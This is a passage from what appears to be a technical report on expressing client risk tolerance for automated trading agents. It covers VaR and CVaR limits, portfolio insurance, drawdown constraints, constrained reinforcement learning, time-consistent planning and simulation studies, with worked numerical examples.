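An agent can exploit a VaR limit without access to unusual trades, because it can produce a similar pattern of gains and losses by trading ordinary stocks over time. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) derived the best strategy for an investor who maximises expected utility at a fixed date, subject to a cap on the probability of ending with wealth below a floor. They assumed that the investor can trade continuously and insure against any outcome at a price.

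Insurance against the worst markets costs more, relative to its probability of paying out, than insurance against mildly bad ones. The investor therefore insures against the mildly bad outcomes, so that wealth ends exactly at the floor, and leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to the full probability that the limit allows. Which outcomes go uninsured does not depend on gamma or on wealth. Paying for this insurance leaves the investor with less in every outcome outside the insured range, including the worst ones.

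One of Basak and Shapiro's examples assumes log utility, a one-year horizon, a market with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and a 1% limit on the probability of losing more than 10%. Under their solution, a client who starts with $100,000 has a 1% chance of ending below $90,000, compared with 28% without the limit. However, at the edge of the worst 1% of market outcomes, the client has about $40,000 with the limit and about $45,000 without it. In slightly better markets, the client with the limit has $90,000, and never ends with an amount between about $40,000 and $90,000.

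The investor's behaviour before the deadline is also troubling. When the market has fallen and it is uncertain whether the account can finish above the floor, the investor holds more stocks than one without a limit, betting on a return to $90,000. This resembles the gambling with losses that prospect theory describes, but this investor has no taste for gambling and takes the risk because of the limit.

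In the cases Basak and Shapiro calculated, the VaR limit made losses in the worst outcomes only 1% to 10% larger than they would be with no limit. Their alternative limits the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. An investor under that limit buys some protection even in the worst markets and never holds more stocks than an investor without a limit. In many realistic cases, worst-case losses were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the alternative, though they were almost equal for an investor with a gamma of 2 and a three-month horizon.

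If many agents follow the same kind of limit, they may also affect prices. In Basak and Shapiro's model, VaR-limited investors make the market more volatile when it falls and less volatile when it rises. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended this work and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility but sometimes make extreme losses more likely.

### Exposure caps and volatility targets

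Simpler limits apply to the holdings themselves. For example, an exposure cap might allow at most 60% of the portfolio in stocks. This cap needs no forecast, and anyone can check it. On the day in October 1987 when US stocks fell 23%, a portfolio with 60% in stocks that matched the market would have lost 13.8% of its value on its stocks. But the cap doesn't restrict which stocks the agent holds, so an agent seeking the highest expected return may fill the 60% with the most volatile ones.

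A volatility target adjusts for this by scaling the holding to forecast volatility, but it relies on that forecast being accurate. If a calm market leads the agent to expect volatility of 10%, a 10% target allows it to put everything into stocks, and it would then lose the full 23% in a fall like that of 1987. The agent cuts its holding only after the higher volatility shows up in its data.

### Portfolio insurance

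A limit on total losses needs a rule that reacts to the losses themselves. The best-known is constant-proportion portfolio insurance. The designer sets a floor, and the difference between the portfolio's value and the floor is the cushion. The agent keeps a fixed multiple m of the cushion in stocks and the rest in safe assets:

amount in stocks = m × (portfolio value − floor).

Suppose a client starts with $100,000, the floor is $90,000, m is 5, and cash earns nothing. The agent starts with $50,000 in stocks. Stocks then fall 10% three times and recover in three equal steps to their original price, and the agent adjusts its holding after each move.

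| Stock move | Portfolio value | Cushion | New stock holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| −10% | $95,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| −10% | $92,500 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| −10% | $91,250 | $1,250 | $6,250 |
| +11.1% | $91,944 | $1,944 | $9,722 |
| +11.1% | $93,025 | $3,025 | $15,123 |
| +11.1% | $94,705 | $4,705 | $23,525 |

Stocks are back where they started, but the client has lost 5.3%, because the agent sold on the way down and held little during the recovery. A 20% fall before the agent could trade would have been worse, because it would have removed the whole cushion and left $90,000 in cash. Five times zero is zero, so the agent would never buy stocks again. Practitioners call this cash-locked. Gaspar and Sousa, in *Design risk*, found in simulations that it can happen even when stocks end at several times their initial price. The size of the multiplier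 and the length of the investment affected the probability more than the behaviour of the stocks. They did not find the same problem with a multiplier of 1, which amounts to putting $10,000 in stocks and leaving it there.

A sudden fall of more than 1/m takes the portfolio below the floor. If m is 5, a one-day drop of 23% turns the initial $100,000 into $88,500. In *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, Cont and Tankov (2007) point out that a model without jumps leads to the absurd conclusion that a designer could raise the expected return without limit and without risk by raising the multiplier. The agent in such a model can always trade before the cushion runs out, so the floor is safe at any multiplier.

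They therefore added jumps to the model and estimated their frequency from ten years of daily prices for Microsoft and General Motors. A 5% chance of breaking the floor within five years corresponds to a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors. With a multiplier of 3, the chance for Microsoft is below 0.01% under their formula. The client's risk tolerance then has two parts, the floor and an acceptable probability of breaking it.

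The loss can also be large when the portfolio falls below the floor. Cont and Tankov found a much higher expected loss for the Microsoft portfolio, because Microsoft's strong growth before a crash would have increased the cushion and therefore the amount invested in stocks.

### Drawdown limits

A fixed floor protects the starting amount but not later gains. A drawdown limit raises the floor each time the portfolio reaches a new high. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, solved this problem for an investor with constant relative risk aversion whose wealth W must never fall below a fraction α of its highest value so far, M. The best amount to hold in stocks is again proportional to the surplus above the floor:

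amount in stocks = m × (W − αM).

If a client's wealth is at its peak of $100,000 and the drawdown limit is 10%, α is 0.9, the floor is $90,000 and the surplus is $10,000. With an m of 1.54, the agent holds $15,400 in stocks. If stocks fall 20%, wealth drops to $96,920 and the floor stays at $90,000, so the surplus shrinks to $6,920 and the agent reduces its stocks to about $10,700. If stocks instead rise 20%, wealth reaches $103,080 and the floor rises to $92,772. The surplus grows only to $10,308, so the agent again sells, reducing its stocks from $18,480 to about $15,900. At a new high, each further dollar gained adds only 10 cents to the surplus, while each dollar lost reduces it by a full dollar. Grossman and Zhou show that the stock holding is therefore expected to fall when wealth is at its peak and to rise when wealth is close to the floor.

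The multiple m depends on gamma, but a strict limit makes gamma much less important. Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2017), in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments*, cite a result by Cherny and Obłój for long horizons. An investor with a given gamma and a drawdown limit matches one with no limit and a gamma of

γ + α(1 − γ),

in the sense that both achieve the same long-run growth rate of expected utility, and a formula converts one portfolio into the other. Under a 10% limit, a gamma of 1 stays at 1 and a gamma of 10 becomes 1.9. In the previous section's stock example, where stocks earn 5% more than cash with a volatility of 18%, m is the Merton share for this adjusted gamma. At a new high, the two clients hold 15% and 8% of their wealth in stocks. Without a limit, they would hold 154% and 15%.

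Kardaras and colleagues also show that, with continuous prices, one strategy almost surely outgrows every other that respects the limit. This strategy invests the surplus in the Kelly portfolio, and their formulas imply that it grows at 1 − α times the Kelly rate. A 10% drawdown limit therefore leaves a tenth of the Kelly growth rate, or 0.39% a year above cash in the stock example. That is less than the 0.7% that a client with a gamma of 10 and no limit would get. Clients who ask for a maximum drawdown of 10% may not realise that it requires such a cautious portfolio.

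The strategy is fairly safe from price gaps because, at m = 1.54, stocks would have to fall 65% at once to break the floor. But *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) proves that the strategy can lose its long-run advantage when the investor trades only at separate dates, as real agents do.

### Limits in reinforcement learning

For an agent that learns by trial and error, the standard way to state a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which here measures risk, and a limit d. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

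maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes the usual method of solving it. The designer combines the two parts in a single expression, the Lagrangian,

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is a price on excess risk. Training adjusts the policy quickly to raise this expression and adjusts λ slowly. While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises. When the policy is within the limit, λ falls, which, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, lets training concentrate on the reward again.

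In the stock example, let the reward be the expected return above cash, the cost be the variance, and the limit be 0.01, which corresponds to a volatility of 10%. The agent cannot borrow, λ starts at zero, and each round adds 20 times the variance above the limit to λ. The agent begins with 100% in stocks and a variance of 0.0324, so λ rises to 0.45, which is still too low to change the portfolio. Over the next rounds, the share in stocks falls to 86%, 66%, 61% and 59%. It eventually settles at 56%, where the volatility is 10% and λ is 1.39. Since mean-variance utility subtracts γ/2 times the variance, a 10% volatility limit corresponds to a γ of 2.78 in this market.

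*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that in practice the multiplier often overshoots and oscillates, which makes learning unstable and the resulting policy poor.

The limit also applies only to the average cost. If the cost is the largest drawdown in each run and d is 10%, a policy satisfies the limit even if half of its runs have a drawdown of 5% and the other half 15%. A designer can instead set the cost to 1 for runs whose drawdown exceeds 10% and to 0 for the others, and limit the average to 0.05. This caps the probability of a breach at 5% but shares VaR's weakness, because a drawdown of 60% counts the same as one of 11%.

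### When a penalty and a limit agree

Many designers subtract a fixed penalty for risk instead of using a changing multiplier. The right fixed penalty can lead to the same policy as a limit, as the gamma of 2.78 did above. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, states that some multiplier gives the solution to the constrained problem if the problem meets some regularity conditions and has a property called strong duality. Otherwise, the penalty only approximates the limit.

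Suppose an agent must choose one of three funds and cannot mix them. The conservative fund has an expected return of 2% and a CVaR of 5%, the balanced fund 3% and 12%, and the growth fund 6% and 20%. Under a CVaR limit of 12%, the agent chooses the balanced fund. If it instead maximises return minus λ times CVaR, the balanced fund beats the conservative one only when λ is below 0.14, and beats the growth fund only when λ is above 0.375, so no value of λ makes the agent choose it. As λ rises, the agent switches directly from the growth fund, which breaks the limit, to the conservative fund, which is far more cautious than the client asked for. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing fixed penalties with constraints in deep learning, proves that the same can happen with a continuous range of choices.

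In this example, the problem disappears if the agent can mix funds, because a blend of the conservative and growth funds offers a higher return than the balanced fund with the same or lower CVaR. The problem can remain when the limit is on VaR or when the policy is a neural network.

Some designers penalise only the amount by which risk exceeds the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty such as the squared excess typically enforces the limit exactly only as its coefficient approaches infinity. The penalty for a tiny breach is almost zero, so the extra return usually outweighs it. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can enforce it with a finite coefficient, but only under further conditions. Large coefficients also often make trained policies too conservative.

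Even a perfect match holds only in the market where the designer found it. The following table compares a 10% volatility limit with a fixed gamma of 2.78, assuming the agent forecasts each market correctly and can borrow.

| Expected return of stocks above cash | Volatility of stocks | Share in stocks under the limit | Share in stocks with fixed gamma | Portfolio volatility with fixed gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
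| 5% | 18% | 56% | 56% | 10% |
| 5% | 36% | 28% | 14% | 5% |
| 5% | 9% | 111% | 222% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 56% | 6% | 1% |

The two agree only while the Sharpe ratio of stocks stays the same. In a calm market with the same expected return, the fixed penalty leads to twice the permitted volatility. The last row shows the opposite problem. Gamma specifies how much return the client wants in exchange for risk, but a limit specifies only the maximum risk. An agent that maximises return under a limit therefore uses the whole limit whenever it expects stocks to beat cash by any margin, here exposing the client to 10% volatility for an extra return of less than 0.3% a year.

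If the client cares about the limit itself, the designer can keep adjusting the multiplier after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this with policies that take the current multiplier as an input. The multiplier rises when results fall short of the target and falls when they exceed it. The agent can then respond to a changed market without retraining, but only after the change has affected its results.

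### What a client can understand and check

A maximum loss of 10% is easier for a client to understand than a gamma of 5, and easier to check against an account statement. This is probably part of why Xia and colleagues list drawdown controls and stop-loss rules, which sell an asset after a set loss, among the risk controls for trading agents.

The phrase is ambiguous, however. The client may mean 10% below the starting amount or below the peak, and on any day or only at the end of the year. The client may also want a guarantee against larger losses, or only want them to be rare. The phrase also doesn't specify how much risk to take above the floor. The portfolio insurance agent above started with 50% in stocks and the drawdown-limited agent with 15%, although both had a floor of $90,000.

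A gamma of 5 specifies the trade-off precisely, but most clients can't tell from it what might happen to their money. In the stock example, it means holding 31% in stocks, with a 39% chance that the portfolio will be 10% below its starting value at some point if cash earns nothing. A client can judge those figures, but both depend on the agent's forecast, so the client can't use the holdings to check the gamma.

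Even with a loss limit, a record without losses is limited evidence that an agent is respecting the limit. An agent that made the lopsided trade from the beginning of this section every month, using the whole account each time, would have a 61% chance of going a year without a loss. In that case, the client's statement would show a 27% gain and no drawdown.

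## Theory: risk tolerance over many periods

An agent that trades every day makes about 250 decisions a year, but a client usually cares about their combined result. The designer therefore has to turn a preference about the whole year into a rule for each day. This is easy for expected return but much harder for most measures of risk. An agent designed without accounting for this can abandon its plan even when nothing unexpected has happened.

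### The Bellman equation

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward, and the Bellman equation reduces this problem to one decision at a time. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest expected total reward from step t onwards in state s, which for an investor might consist of wealth, holdings and market signals. Then

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ E[r + Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. A computer can start at the last step and work backwards to find the best action in every state. Researchers call this dynamic programming, and many learning algorithms estimate the same values from experience.

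The equation works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the agent can summarise everything that might happen after tomorrow in a single number for each state. Variance doesn't combine this way. The variance of a year's result includes both the uncertainty that will remain tomorrow and the difference between the results the agent can expect after a good day and after a bad one. That difference depends on more than one state, so it can't be included in any single state's number.

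### Preferences that fit the equation

Log utility can be turned into a daily reward without any changes. Daily log returns add up to the log return over the whole period, so an agent that maximises their expected sum also maximises expected log final wealth exactly.

With other power utilities, adding up the utility of each day's return gives the wrong answer. Suppose gamma is 2, so that utility is −1/W, and the agent must choose between two funds with known returns. The first gains 50% and then loses 20%, turning $100 into $120. The second gains 8% twice, turning $100 into $116.64. The summed utilities are −1/1.5 − 1/0.8 = −1.92 for the first fund and −2/1.08 = −1.85 for the second, so the agent chooses the second fund, which leaves the client with less money.

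The solution is to reward only the utility of final wealth and to include current wealth in the state. The objective is then an ordinary average, and the Bellman equation applies. If the designer wants a daily reward, it can be the day's change in U(W), because these changes add up to the final utility minus a constant.

Exponential utility has its own version of the equation. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

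Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { r + (1/β) log E[exp(β Vₜ₊₁(s′))] }.

A negative β makes the agent cautious, a positive one makes it seek risk, and as β approaches zero the equation becomes the ordinary one. Power utility belongs to the same family because final wealth is the exponential of the total log return. For a client with a gamma of 5, this equation applies exactly, with log returns as rewards and a β of 1 − 5 = −4.

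*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that for problems of fixed length without discounting, the expected total and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly, even if the program tracks the whole distribution of future rewards. The proof relies on two properties that such an objective must have. First, if the agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble must not reverse the preference. Second, adding the same sure amount to both must not reverse it either. CVaR and mean-variance scoring lack the first property, and power utility measured in dollars lacks the second. This is why an agent with power utility needs to know its current wealth.

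Discounting narrows the choice further. Many learning systems multiply rewards by a factor below 1 for each step of delay, and Marthe and colleagues note that exponential utility then no longer qualifies unless its coefficient changes at every step. With a factor of 0.99 per day, the risk aversion of an agent that maximises the exponential utility of the discounted total falls steadily, reaching 8% of its initial level after 250 days.

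In an example from Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, an agent chooses every second period between a bold gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability and a cautious one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The risk aversion coefficient is 1 and the discount factor is 1/2 per period. If the agent applies the utility function to the discounted total, the best plan is to take the cautious gamble once and then the bold one every time. If it applies the function afresh at each step, it takes the cautious gamble every time. Setting the coefficient to 1 therefore does not alone determine how the agent will behave.

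Caution also slows learning. Fei and colleagues measured regret, the total amount by which an agent's policies fall short of the best one while it learns. Their bounds on regret grow exponentially with both the size of β and the number of steps in an episode, and they prove that algorithms with the usual rate of learning cannot avoid this growth in the worst case. A plausible reason is that a very cautious objective depends heavily on rare, terrible sequences of events, which the agent must encounter before it can learn about them.

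### How a plan comes apart

Suppose an agent scores results by their average minus 0.01 times their variance. The agent tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the agent receives 40. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble with equal chances of paying 0 or 22.

| Choice after tails | Average, before the toss | Variance, before the toss | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
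|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 10 | 25 | 225 | 22.75 | 10 |
| Gamble on 0 or 22 | 25.5 | 270.75 | 22.79 | 9.79 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to gamble if the coin lands on tails. But once it does, taking the sure 10 is better, even though the agent had planned for this outcome and its scoring rule hasn't changed.

The preference reverses because the gamble raises the average result after tails from 10 to 11, closer to the 40 that heads pays. Before the toss, this smaller gap partly offsets the variance the gamble adds. After tails, the 40 is no longer possible, so the benefit disappears. Exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.02 penalises small risks as heavily as the variance penalty does, but avoids the reversal. Its certainty equivalents are higher for the sure 10 than for the gamble both before the toss (22.78 against 22.65) and after tails (10 against 9.80).

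A plan is time-consistent if its later steps are still the best choice when the time comes to take them. An agent that redoes a mean-variance optimization of year-end wealth every morning does not have a time-consistent plan. Each day it chooses the first step of a strategy that it will probably not complete. Any forecast it gave the client at the start, such as a range of likely year-end values, was based on the first day's strategy, which it has probably abandoned.

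Replanning can also cost money. Suppose someone offers the agent a sure 22.77 before the toss. The agent refuses because it expects to follow a plan worth 22.79. But it abandons that plan after tails, so the plan it actually follows is worth only 22.75. By the agent's own standard, the client would have been better off with the offer.

### Committing to a plan

The simplest remedy is to calculate the plan once and follow it. This gives the highest score by the standard the client set on the first day, and it is easier for a program than for a person because a program can be written not to reconsider. But the agent will sometimes do things that the client would reject at the time, such as gambling on 0 or 22 when a sure 10 is available. The plan should also change if the client's circumstances change, but not merely because time has passed, so the designer needs a way to tell the two apart.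 A language-model agent that reads the same mandate every morning without a record of its plan probably makes a new plan each time.

Alternatively, the agent can look for a plan that it would have no reason to change later, even though another plan scores higher on the first day. It works backwards from the last date, choosing the best action at each date given what it predicts it will choose later. In the coin example, it foresees that it will take the sure 10, so it values the toss at 22.75 and accepts the offer of 22.77. Basak and Chabakauri (2010) derived such a plan for a mean-variance investor. Under Merton's assumptions, and if cash earns nothing, the investor holds a fixed number of dollars in stocks, as an investor with exponential utility would.

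### Remembering the running total

An agent that commits to a plan still needs a way to calculate it when the Bellman equation fails. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) solves this for CVaR by adding one number to the state. The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which finds CVaR by searching over a threshold z. Once z is fixed, the objective is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming works as long as the agent tracks how far it is from the threshold. If z is $10,000 and the agent loses $4,000, it continues with a threshold of $6,000. A computer solves the problem for every starting threshold and picks the one that gives the lowest CVaR.

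One test of the method uses a gambler who starts with 5 units of capital and plays five games. Before each game, she decides how much to bet. She wins with a probability of 0.8, and the bets pay even money. The best policy was calculated for each of several shares of worst cases, and each policy was simulated 100,000 times. The table gives the average final capital in the worst 87.7%, 33.9% and 2.5% of runs.

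| Share of worst cases the policy was designed for | Worst 87.7% | Worst 33.9% | Worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.7% | 36.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 33.9% | 9.91 | 8.19 | 0 |
| 7.95% | 5.94 | 5.85 | 3.96 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first policy bets everything in every game, so the gambler ends with 160 units about a third of the time and otherwise with nothing. The last policy never bets, although the odds are strongly in her favour. CVaR can therefore represent the whole range from aggressive growth to preserving capital, but a client can't easily predict what the agent will do from the percentage alone. For example, protection "in the worst 88% of cases" sounds cautious, but here it leads to losing everything about two-thirds of the time.

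The method's main drawback is the computing time it needs. The extra number can take any value, and Bäuerle and Ott describe the calculation as quite hard in practice, because testing a single threshold means solving a complete decision problem. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that algorithms with added state variables typically need more computing. The idea is still widely useful. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) applies it to VaR, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) applies it to a broader class of risk measures for whole periods.

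The running total makes the first plan computable, but an agent that replanned from scratch halfway through the year would still choose differently. Bäuerle and Ott point out that this problem goes away if the client fixes the loss threshold instead of the percentage. If a client mainly wants to avoid losing more than $10,000, the agent can replan during the year and still make the same choices, provided it subtracts the losses so far from that limit. This doesn't hold for a client who wants protection in the worst 5% of years, because the set of worst years changes as the year goes on.

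### A shortcut that fails

For several years, many researchers used a method for CVaR that seemed more efficient. Instead of the running total, the agent tracks its current risk level, a number between 0 and 1 that changes after each step. A bounded number is easier to handle, and solving the problem once seemed to give the best policy for every level of risk tolerance.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can give the wrong answer however finely it divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, the agent maximises its average reward in the worst half of cases. It starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of winning 100. In the second, it receives 10.

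If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of cases consists of the first state and averages 0. If it gambles, there is a 20% chance overall of losing 50, and the rest of the worst half consists of cases that pay 10, so the average is

(0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

The best possible score is therefore 0. The shortcut gives a score of 4, which no policy achieves, and at that point it ranks the gamble and the sure 0 equally.

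The error comes from reversing two steps. CVaR is equivalent to letting an imaginary opponent shift probability towards bad outcomes, within limits, after the agent has chosen its policy. The shortcut lets the agent choose its best response after the opponent has moved, so it overstates how well the agent can do. Hau and colleagues found that the risk-level method is correct for evaluating a fixed policy's CVaR and for optimising VaR, and that their result does not affect methods based on the running total.

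Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, went further by constructing a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at all starting risk levels. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk profile. This matters for firms that want to train one agent with an adjustable risk setting, at least if the setting specifies a CVaR level and the agent uses this shortcut.

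### Measuring risk afresh at each step

Another way to restore the Bellman equation is to change what the agent maximises. The designer replaces the average in the equation with a risk-adjusted value ρ:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ ρ(r + Vₜ₊₁(s′)).

Researchers call this a nested or recursive risk measure. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* derives dynamic programming equations for such measures over both fixed and unlimited horizons. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) proves that a version of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, converges for a family of these objectives. The agent doesn't need to keep a running total, and its plan is time-consistent by construction.

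The designer gives up a clear meaning for the risk setting. Suppose an agent keeps $100,000 in stocks, and its daily gains and losses are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1,000. The average loss in the worst 5% of years is about $32,600. If the agent instead applies the 5% CVaR each day, the 250 daily values of $2,063 add up to a loss of $516,000, five times the value of the stocks, because the nested measure treats every day as one of the worst 5%. To match the yearly figure, the designer would have to make the agent average over the worst 94% of cases each day.

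A client could hardly be expected to choose that number. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also find a risk measure for the total somewhat easier to interpret than a nested one. The two measures give the same result for exponential utility without discounting, which is another reason that utility function is popular.

### Risk-sensitive Q-learning in continuous time

Xie (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, combined the running-total method with an agent that can trade at any moment. The objective is the maximum over η of

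η + E[φ(Z − η)],

where Z is the total reward and φ is a concave utility function. The agent in effect sets aside a sure amount η and uses φ to judge how far the result deviates from it. Different choices of φ give exponential utility, CVaR or mean-variance scoring. During training, the objective also includes a bonus for varied actions, so that the agent explores.

Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of taking an action for one time step. As the step shrinks towards zero, so does the action's effect, and all actions look increasingly alike in value. Xie's algorithm, CT-RS-q, therefore estimates the action's effect per unit of time. In each training episode, the agent picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. It also tracks its rewards so far and the discount that applies to later ones. After the episode, the algorithm adjusts its estimates to remove any predictable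 error in how they changed over time. After training, it searches for the best η and follows the corresponding policy.

In the portfolio simulation, an agent invests $1 for one year in two independent assets. The first has an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 10%, and the second has 25% and 12%. The agent can borrow and sell short without limit or cost. Its score is average final wealth minus half the variance.

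| Policy | Average return | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each asset | 22% | 10% | 1.217 |
| CT-RS-q | 82% | 87% | 1.437 |
| Exact optimum | 71% | 72% | 1.453 |

The trained agent achieved 93% of the possible improvement in score over the equal split, but it took about a fifth more risk than the optimal policy, a difference that barely shows in the score. Xie says the higher return comes with "slightly larger volatility", but the standard deviation is nine times that of the equal split. The test was also fairly easy because Xie gave the agent formulas with the same shape as the exact solution, so it only had to learn eight numbers. Two of them were still somewhat off after training.

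The high volatility comes mostly from the mandate. According to Xie's formula for the optimum, for every dollar the agent owns, it starts by selling short $4.44 of the first asset and putting $5.44 into the second. If the penalty on variance were ten times as large, the agent would start with 11% in the first asset and 89% in the second, without borrowing.

The formula also shows how much the holdings of a committed agent and a replanning agent can differ. The next table gives the amount each would hold in the second asset halfway through the year, as a multiple of the client's wealth.

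| Wealth at mid-year | Original plan | New plan made at mid-year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| $1.50 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The original plan invests as if to reach a final wealth of about $2.71, so it takes more risk after losses and less after gains. If a client lost a fifth of their money, the committed agent would raise its holding from 5.4 times their original wealth to 8.9 times what remained. The agent would be following its mandate exactly, but many clients would probably want to stop it.

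## Simulations: agents trained under different risk settings

Researchers test a risk setting in simulation by retraining the same agent with only that setting changed. If more cautious settings lead to smaller positions and steadier returns, the setting works in that market, though it may work differently in another. Simulated profits are weak evidence because most of these tests replay past prices as if the agent's own orders never moved them.

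### Penalising variance

Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on four sets of cryptocurrency prices. The reward was the average log return minus λ times the variance, minus a penalty for trading. Each network takes the last 30 half-hours of prices as input and outputs portfolio weights. Since trades don't affect prices in the simulation, the program can calculate what any other weights would have earned and adjust the network to raise the reward. The next table shows the results on about two months of later prices as λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.1.

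| Market | Volatility per half-hour | Largest drawdown | Final wealth per $1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto-A | 2.16% → 1.85% | 38.9% → 31.6% | 32 → 9.8 |
| Crypto-B | 2.43% → 2.30% | 26.1% → 26.1% | 9,843 → 3,353 |
| Crypto-C | 1.06% → 0.97% | 23.7% → 20.1% | 4.8 → 2.4 |
| Crypto-D | 1.32% → 1.17% | 20.3% → 16.5% | 538 → 196 |

Volatility fell in every market, but only by 5% to 14% for a thousandfold increase in λ. In Crypto-B, the largest drawdown didn't change. The drop in volatility was small because gamma, which is 1 + 2λ under Merton's assumptions, rises only from about 1 to 1.2. The experiment therefore never tested a setting for a cautious client.

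The final column is not a believable forecast, because an agent that turned $1 million into $9.8 billion in two months would soon place orders larger than the market could absorb. The simulation also treats bitcoin as risk-free cash, so an agent that moves into bitcoin can look perfectly safe while a client who spends dollars loses half their money.

### The entropic objective

Nass and colleagues' results, in which returns became steadier but lower as γ rose from 0.1 to 10, came from a different training method. The program draws portfolios at random around a current best guess, records the return R of each, and shifts the guess away from those that did badly. Each draw counts in proportion to

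e^(−γ(R − ψ)),

where ψ is the current certainty equivalent. A return one unit below ψ counts 1.1 times as much as a return equal to ψ when γ is 0.1, and 2.7 times as much when γ is 1. At a γ of 5 it counts 148 times as much, and at 10 about 22,000 times. A shortfall of one unit was nothing unusual in this simulation, where the riskiest asset had a standard deviation of 2. At high settings, a handful of bad draws can therefore determine each step of training.

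Caution also interferes with exploration. The agent learns by varying its choices, but this makes its returns less predictable, which the objective penalises. In a small test problem, Nass and colleagues found that risk-averse updates always reduced the variation in the agent's choices, and they warn that this can end learning too early. A portfolio that looks cautious may simply be one the agent settled on before finding anything better.

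### Penalising only surprises

Some of the variance in an agent's results comes from changes it can see in advance. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: a Martingale Approach to Reward Uncertainty*, separate these changes from surprises, meaning differences between the reward an agent receives and the reward it could expect when it acted. Their method penalises only the surprises:

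adjusted reward = R − (β/2)(R − R̄)²,

where R̄ is the average reward for that action in that state. The agent estimates R̄ during training by keeping a running average.

In their portfolio simulation, the agent has five units to invest at each of 20 steps. It can put them in a safe asset or a risky one, or leave them uninvested. The interest rate on the safe asset is known at each step but depends on the state of the market. As β rose, the agent trained on surprises moved from the risky asset to the safe one. An agent trained with an ordinary variance penalty moved out of both, giving up interest it was certain to receive, because the changing interest rate made its total less predictable.

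The surprise penalty is also weak in one respect because, at any value of β, it leaves out the risk that interest rates fall next year, which matters to a client who lives on interest.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

A designer who doesn't want to choose a coefficient might reward the agent for its Sharpe ratio instead. Sood and colleagues used a daily version, the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes the ratio. They credit it to work by John Moody, Matthew Saffell and others.

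Let A be a running average of returns above cash and B a running average of their squares. After a new return R, they become

A + η(R − A) and B + η(R² − B),

where η is a small number that sets how quickly old returns lose their influence. The Sharpe ratio is S = A / √(B − A²). Differentiating it with respect to η, and then setting η to zero, gives the reward

D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2).

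This becomes easier to read if σ is the running volatility, √(B − A²), and z = (R − A)/σ is the number of standard deviations by which the return exceeds its average. Then

D = z − (S/2)(z² − 1).

*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) uses this version but leaves out the constant S/2, which today's return doesn't affect. The first term rewards high returns, and the second penalises returns far from the average in either direction. If returns above cash average 0.05% a day with a volatility of 1%, a return two standard deviations above average gets a reward of 1.925, and one equally far below gets −2.075. The reward peaks at a daily gain of about 20% and falls for larger gains.

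Multiplying D by σ turns it into a mean-variance score with a gamma of A/σ², which is 5 in this example. This gamma comes from the agent's own recent returns, not from a client's choice, and it changes with the agent's holdings. In the stock example, where stocks earn 5% a year above cash with a volatility of 18%, the implied gamma is 1.54 for an agent with everything in stocks and 6.2 for an agent with a quarter in stocks. The Merton formula gives the best share in stocks as 100% for the first gamma and 25% for the second. Whatever share the agent already holds is therefore the best one under this reward.

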